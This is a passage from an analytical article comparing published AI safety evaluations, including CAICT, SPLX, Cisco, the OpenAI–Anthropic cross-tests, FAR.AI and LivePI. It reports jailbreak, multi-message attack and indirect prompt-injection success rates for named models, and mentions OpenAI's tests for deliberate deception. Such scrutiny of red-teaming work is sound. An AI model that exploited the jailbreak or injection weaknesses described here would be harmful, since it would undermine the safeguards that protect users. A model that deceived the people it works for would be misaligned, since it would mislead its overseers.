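| High risk | 2 |

CAICT withheld most of the names, but only four models earned one of the two better ratings, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. The same reasoning doesn't work for DeepSeek or Zhipu, because either company could have had all its models among the four.

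CAICT tested no American model, so its ratings can't measure a gap. But they make it harder to dismiss concern about Chinese models as American politics, since a Chinese state institute put 11 of 15 models in the medium or high category.

CAICT depends on the companies it rates to volunteer, so it has little reason to embarrass them. It recruits them through an industry alliance, and it invited them to register for the 2026 round, with certificates to follow. In one published result where it did name the model, 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. CAICT ran that test with Ant Group, which is part-owned by DeepSeek's rival Alibaba.

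The anonymous results can also be too vague to use. According to ChinAI, CAICT reported a 200% increase in harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model when it was attacked. That means the rate tripled, but it could have gone from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%, and only the second would be alarming.

### Companies that sell protection

SplxAI found that Grok 4 resisted almost no attacks without a system prompt, but it was just as critical of OpenAI. In April 2025, it found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to allow intentional misuse, CyberScoop reported. In August, under its new name SPLX, it tested GPT-5 the day after launch and called it "not enterprise-ready by default". SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) uses scores from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

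| System prompt | GPT-5, security | GPT-5, safety | GPT-4o, security | GPT-4o, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.26 | 13.57 | 81.95 | 20.06 |
| Basic | 43.27 | 57.15 | 52.37 | 94.54 |
| Hardened by SPLX's software | 55.40 | 51.57 | 94.40 | 97.62 |

SPLX doesn't seem to favour incumbents. With a basic prompt, Grok 4 scored about 91 on security, twice GPT-5's score, though the two basic prompts may have differed. Given its commercial interest, SPLX is more likely to be biased towards making every new model look unsafe unless the customer buys its products. Both posts fit that pattern, and the GPT-5 post ends with an offer of a free scan.

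The scores themselves are inconsistent. Without a system prompt, SplxAI gave GPT-4o 81.95 on security, but a month earlier it had given the model 33.78, and neither post explains the difference. The lower figure is probably right, because GPT-4o's security score would then rise with each better prompt (34, 52, 94) instead of falling by 30 points when a developer adds safety instructions.

The post also says that SPLX's hardening software brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", but in its own table, hardening lowered GPT-5's safety score from 57 to 52. United Nations University reported 97% and 55% as safety scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5, but these are SPLX's overall scores.

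SPLX's conclusion that GPT-4o is more robust than GPT-5 also conflicts with other testers' results. GPT-4o did badly in Cisco's early test, and GPT-5 had a nearly perfect HarmBench score on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark. SPLX's posts are useful evidence that a system prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, but poor evidence about which company's model is safer.

Cisco also sells AI security, but its recent work is much easier to check. Its January 2025 test of DeepSeek-R1 used 50 prompts. In May 2026 Cisco published tests of 15 closed models with 2,006 single-message prompts for each, along with almost 7,000 attacks spread over several messages. It gives margins of error and says that the results don't describe finished products with their own instructions and filters. Two of its findings are awkward for anyone hoping for a simple ranking:

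- Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR on single messages (2.19%), but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest over several messages (7.89%, against 11.16% for Claude).
- Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its ASR over several messages by about 45 points.

The multi-message attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model. Attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the effective sample is probably smaller than the number of attacks. The gap of about three points between Nova and Claude could therefore easily be due to chance, but the effect of switching on reasoning is far too large to be explained that way.

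### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and on 27 August they published the results. Both sets of tests covered Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its filters for the other's tests.

A company that tests a competitor has a reason to find fault, but Anthropic and OpenAI each knew that the other was about to publish too. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two companies also exchanged results beforehand to avoid misunderstandings.

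OpenAI (2025) asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguised versions. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini but better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between Claude and the two stronger models. The grader tended to mark a response as harmful when the model steered the user towards something legitimate instead of refusing bluntly, and Claude did this more often.

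The scoring method magnified such errors because OpenAI's main score averaged only the most harmful tenth of the responses. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the grader wrongly flags 5% of its responses, an ordinary average would give it 0.95 out of 1. Half of the worst tenth would be false alarms, so the model would score about 0.5 under OpenAI's method. OpenAI could have published its lead over Claude without this check, so the admission makes the rest of its report more credible.

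Bowman and colleagues used an AI agent built on Claude to hold long simulated conversations with each model. A second Claude model scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. They found o3 about as well behaved as Anthropic's own best models, or better, and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. In their summary they praise o4-mini as much as o3, but in their detailed findings it did worse than Claude on misuse.

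Anthropic's test software had also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. It passed tool instructions as plain text in a format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with that format in about 6% of conversations. This makes o3's good result more convincing. But when a different Claude-based agent looked freely for weaknesses, in 50 sessions per model, o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

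The two reports agree that o3 was at least close to Claude, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were worse at resisting misuse. In mid-2025, choosing between two OpenAI models therefore mattered more than choosing between OpenAI's best reasoning model and Claude. OpenAI also tested for deliberate deception in 13 scenarios, with 100 runs each, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models, even though it had developed the scenarios by attacking one of its own models.

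No challenger took part in the exchange. Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3, but Z.ai published no matching tests of Claude. Anthropic's results on GLM-5.3 deserve more caution than its results on o3, which OpenAI saw before publication. Anthropic also gave no rates for its claim that distilled models lack safeguards.

### Where the testers agree

Testers with different interests agree most about Claude. The table gives the order of four companies' models in five tests.

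| Test | Tester | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a reliable jailbreak | FAR.AI, a nonprofit | Claude and GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| Attacks over several messages | Cisco, which sells AI security | Claude, GPT, then Gemini and Grok without reasoning |
| Responses to a delusional user | University researchers | GPT and Claude, then Gemini and Grok |
| Replayed hijacking attacks | Gray Swan, with UK AISI and AI companies | Claude, then GPT and Grok, then Gemini |
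| Hijacking through documents | LivePI benchmark | Claude, then Gemini and GPT (Grok not listed) |

Claude came first or shared first place every time. GPT was close behind on misuse, but its position on hijacking is less certain. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Local Docs (n=50)* (2026) lists attack success rates of 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, 12% for Kimi K2.5, 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 50% for GLM-5. This is weak evidence, because Wizwand compiles benchmark results automatically and does not describe the attacks. But it puts one challenger, Kimi K2.5, ahead of both OpenAI and Google, and with 50 attempts per model, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 12% and 34%.

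The evidence on DeepSeek is stronger because testers with different interests agree. Cisco, CAISI, FAR.AI and DeepSeek itself all found that jailbreaks got past its models' own refusals most of the time.

Testers disagree more about the other challengers. Moonshot's Kimi models did badly against Holistic AI's jailbreaks but well on Ubicloud's benchmarks, and Grok did badly in FAR.AI's tests but well in F5 Labs'. The testers used different versions of Kimi and Grok, which accounts for some of the disagreement. MiniMax has done well in two outside tests, but neither CAISI nor FAR.AI has reported a jailbreak test of its models.

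Agreement between testers is weaker evidence when they share materials. HELM, Cisco's first test and DeepSeek's safety report all drew on HarmBench, whose prompts are public. If a company had trained its model to refuse those prompts, all three would have overstated the model's safety.

### What an outsider needs to see

An outsider checking a comparison needs to know the exact model versions, where each was hosted, and whether filters and reasoning were on. They also need each model's own rate and the number of prompts it is based on, since a group average such as "U.S. reference models" can hide one weak model. The grader's error rate should be reported separately for each model, because OpenAI's grader penalised Claude more than OpenAI's own models. The tester should also disclose what it sells or advocates and whether the companies saw the results before publication.

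| Comparison | What it discloses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Host, filter settings, number of attacks | Public test questions; exact safety rates, which appear only in charts |
| CAICT's 2025 ratings | Totals for each risk level | Most of the models' names |
| SPLX on GPT-5 | Scores for each type of prompt | The prompts, the number of attacks behind each score and any check on the grader |
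| OpenAI on Claude | Test design, known biases, examples of grader errors | The grader's error rate for each model |
| Cisco in 2026 | Sample sizes, margins of error, limits | Results for finished products with their own safeguards |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Success counts, cost method, grader errors | Some of the attacks, and grader errors on harmful answers from Claude and GPT |

None of them meets the whole standard, though FAR.AI comes closest. FAR.AI has a stake too, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* promotes its own minimum standard for safeguards and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI. But FAR.AI's technical report is detailed enough for readers to find mistakes in the launch post.

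Small record-keeping failures matter too. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July 2026 but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so either someone revised the report later or one of the dates is wrong. NIST marks its DeepSeek announcement as updated in November 2025 without saying what changed. A reader who finds a different figure in an older news story can't tell whether the reporter or the agency changed it.

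Publishing all the test materials isn't always wise, because a list of working jailbreaks helps attackers. A tester can instead give its secret materials to a second tester with different interests, who reruns a sample and publishes the result. UK AISI and CAISI already work together closely enough to do this with CAISI's private hacking and biology requests. Including Gemini and Grok in the rerun would also show how much of the gap depends on CAISI's choice of American models.
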